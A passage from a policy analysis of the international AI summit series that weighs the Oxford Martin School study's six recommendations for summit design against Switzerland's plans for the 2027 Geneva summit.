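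A change of this kind is harder at the OECD. The clause on overriding and decommissioning AI systems stays in its Principles until governments agree to remove it, and permanent staff support the committee that must report on the Principles by 2029. No future host can give the OECD a new theme. The drawback is that the OECD moves slowly and can adopt only text that every member accepts.

The UN Scientific Panel's mandate comes from the General Assembly, and a host country cannot rewrite it. But the mandate doesn't require the panel to study loss of control over AI. The experts chose that subject for their first brief, so they covered it more because they were free to choose than because the mandate was fixed. The mandate also excludes some subjects, most obviously military AI.

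A permanent structure achieves little on its own, because it mostly preserves the agenda it starts with. GPAI had terms of reference, a secretariat and a steering committee, but for years it did almost nothing on frontier risk because its founders had not asked it to.

The summits' loose design also allowed Britain to organise Bletchley in five months. If 28 governments had first had to agree on a charter, Brazil, India and others would have had strong reason to write development into it. The lack of a charter allowed Britain to narrow the agenda and France to widen it later.

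### Six recommendations

The Oxford Martin School study came out on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit and too late to affect it. Its 30 authors include de Zoete, Yoshua Bengio, a Google DeepMind employee and researchers from Beijing and Shanghai, though not all agree with every recommendation.

Their most important proposal is to divide each summit into two tracks. In the first, a core group of governments would discuss advanced AI with the leading companies, and any political declaration would focus on that subject. The host would run a second track on using AI in the public interest and invite many more participants. France could have kept most of its five workstreams under this arrangement. The talks on companies' safety frameworks, which took place in hotels around Paris, would have had an official venue, and ministers in New Delhi would have had a place to discuss Bengio's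 report. But the US would have been in the core group, so Vance could still have blocked a strong text.

Restricting membership would exclude most countries from discussions of the gravest risks. The proposal is to review the membership criteria periodically and to let countries qualify through their experts or regulations as well as their AI industry. This would only partly solve the problem, because poorer countries would struggle to meet any of these criteria.

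A second proposal is for three successive hosts to plan together, following a roadmap that covers several years, while a committee of core members sets the agenda for the first track. Had Britain, South Korea and France written a roadmap in 2024, it would probably have included the thresholds that ministers had just discussed in Seoul, and France would have had to argue openly for dropping them. However, each host would keep "final authority" over what its summit produces, so a determined host could drop them anyway. This concession makes the plan much weaker, but hosts might refuse it otherwise, because a president who cannot shape a summit has less reason to pay for it.

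The third proposal is a small permanent team that would work with each host's own staff. In Paris, it could have published a list of the companies that had met the Seoul deadline, which outsiders still find hard to establish. In New Delhi, it could have reminded ministers that they had missed a target they had set themselves. The team would need money and an institution to house it. The OECD has the experience, but China is not a member, which could make it harder for China to trust the arrangement, according to the paper.

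The other three recommendations would have changed less:

- **Choice of host.** Core members would choose between competing bids two years ahead, and the summit would move from region to region. They would have seen France's plans before voting, but many might have liked them. Bidding also favours rich countries.
- **Timing.** There would be one summit a year and a smaller meeting in between. The core group could have used a meeting in 2025 to return to the thresholds. The cost is more work for officials, and a sharper division between the core group and everyone else.
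- **Links with other bodies.** Regular contact with the UN and the safety institutes would have put test results in front of ministers in both cities. If the summits relied too much on a network without China, though, China might lose interest in them.

All six depend on governments wanting them, and the paper calls sustained political will the main challenge. In February 2025 neither the French nor the American government wanted a summit about catastrophic risk. A secretariat could not have changed their minds, but it could have kept a record of unfinished work for a more willing host.

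### What the Geneva organisers have taken up

Some Swiss plans resemble the recommendations, though the resemblance may come from the informal cooperation between hosts that already existed.

| Recommendation | Plans for Geneva by early December 2026 | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|
| Core track on advanced AI | One theme and two broad priorities for all participants | No |
| Successive hosts plan together | Cooperation with India and the United Arab Emirates, but no published roadmap | Partly |
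| Small permanent team | Swiss ministries prepare the summit and a Swiss delegate coordinates | No |
| Bids settled two years ahead | Switzerland volunteered two years ahead; confirmation came 16 months ahead | Partly |
| Yearly summit and interim meeting | A gap of 16 months, with open preparatory events | No |
| Links with the UN and safety institutes | A UN agency's AI summit alongside; no announced role for the institutes | Partly |

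The choice of host has become more predictable. Switzerland offered in June 2025 to host the 2027 summit (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). In January 2026 it described close cooperation with India but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). When Switzerland's president confirmed the offer there, the United Arab Emirates was already in place as host for 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The three hosts therefore have time to write a joint roadmap if they want one.

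The gap between summits has grown each time, from about six months to nine, then 12 and now 16, even though Bengio found yearly reports too slow for this field. A series of preparatory events called the "Road to Geneva" takes the place of an interim meeting. BAKOM describes it as open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* also advertises a monthly lunch for diplomats and experts. These events may give more people a say, but nobody at them is responsible for checking whether governments and companies kept their earlier promises.

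The Geneva summit will take place alongside AI for Good, a yearly event run by the UN's telecommunications agency, according to the Social Science Research Council's event listing *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. This links the summit to the UN, but doesn't obviously help with frontier risk. Alanoca and Okolo complain that almost half the speakers at AI for Good in 2025 came from technology companies. They may be happier that the summit will also take place alongside a symposium on public participation in AI, which they had praised for giving a place to people the main summits pushed aside.

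On participation, Switzerland is closer to the supporters of a wider summit. According to La Télé, Albert Rösti told the Global Dialogue that Switzerland wanted to emphasise access to AI for everyone, including developing countries. The Federal Council also wants partnerships and joint approaches with "a lasting impact beyond the summit", but its August plan did not include a permanent body to look after them.

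GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable with 42 participants and 55 written submissions. Contributors wanted a small number of workstreams, and several proposed a standing platform in Geneva. The report recommends setting up, before the summit begins, a way to follow up on its results. But frontier risk is not among the report's five priority areas, which are trusted infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy and adoption, human rights and humanitarian law, and access for smaller states.

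That consultation was not a representative survey, and it took place before the accident at OpenAI that prompted the UN panel's first brief. It still shows a danger in the proposal for a permanent secretariat. If Switzerland created one now, with these priorities, it could entrench the wider agenda and make it even harder to return the summits' focus to frontier risk.

Andrey (2026) offers a more suitable model in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*. He wants countries to negotiate rules for the biggest AI risks in Geneva, as they have done for large banks in Basel for over 50 years. Bank supervisors from a limited number of countries meet in Basel, and governments elsewhere often adopt their standards. This model is closer to a core track than anything in the Swiss government's plans.

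The organisers could still add such a track without changing their theme. A closed half-day meeting between the main AI powers and developers would be a small addition, and Britain held a similar session on the second day at Bletchley. It would annoy people who have asked for more openness. Switzerland would also have to explain why it was taking part, since it is not on the Oxford-led study's list of core members. Under the study's rules, only core members could host a summit.
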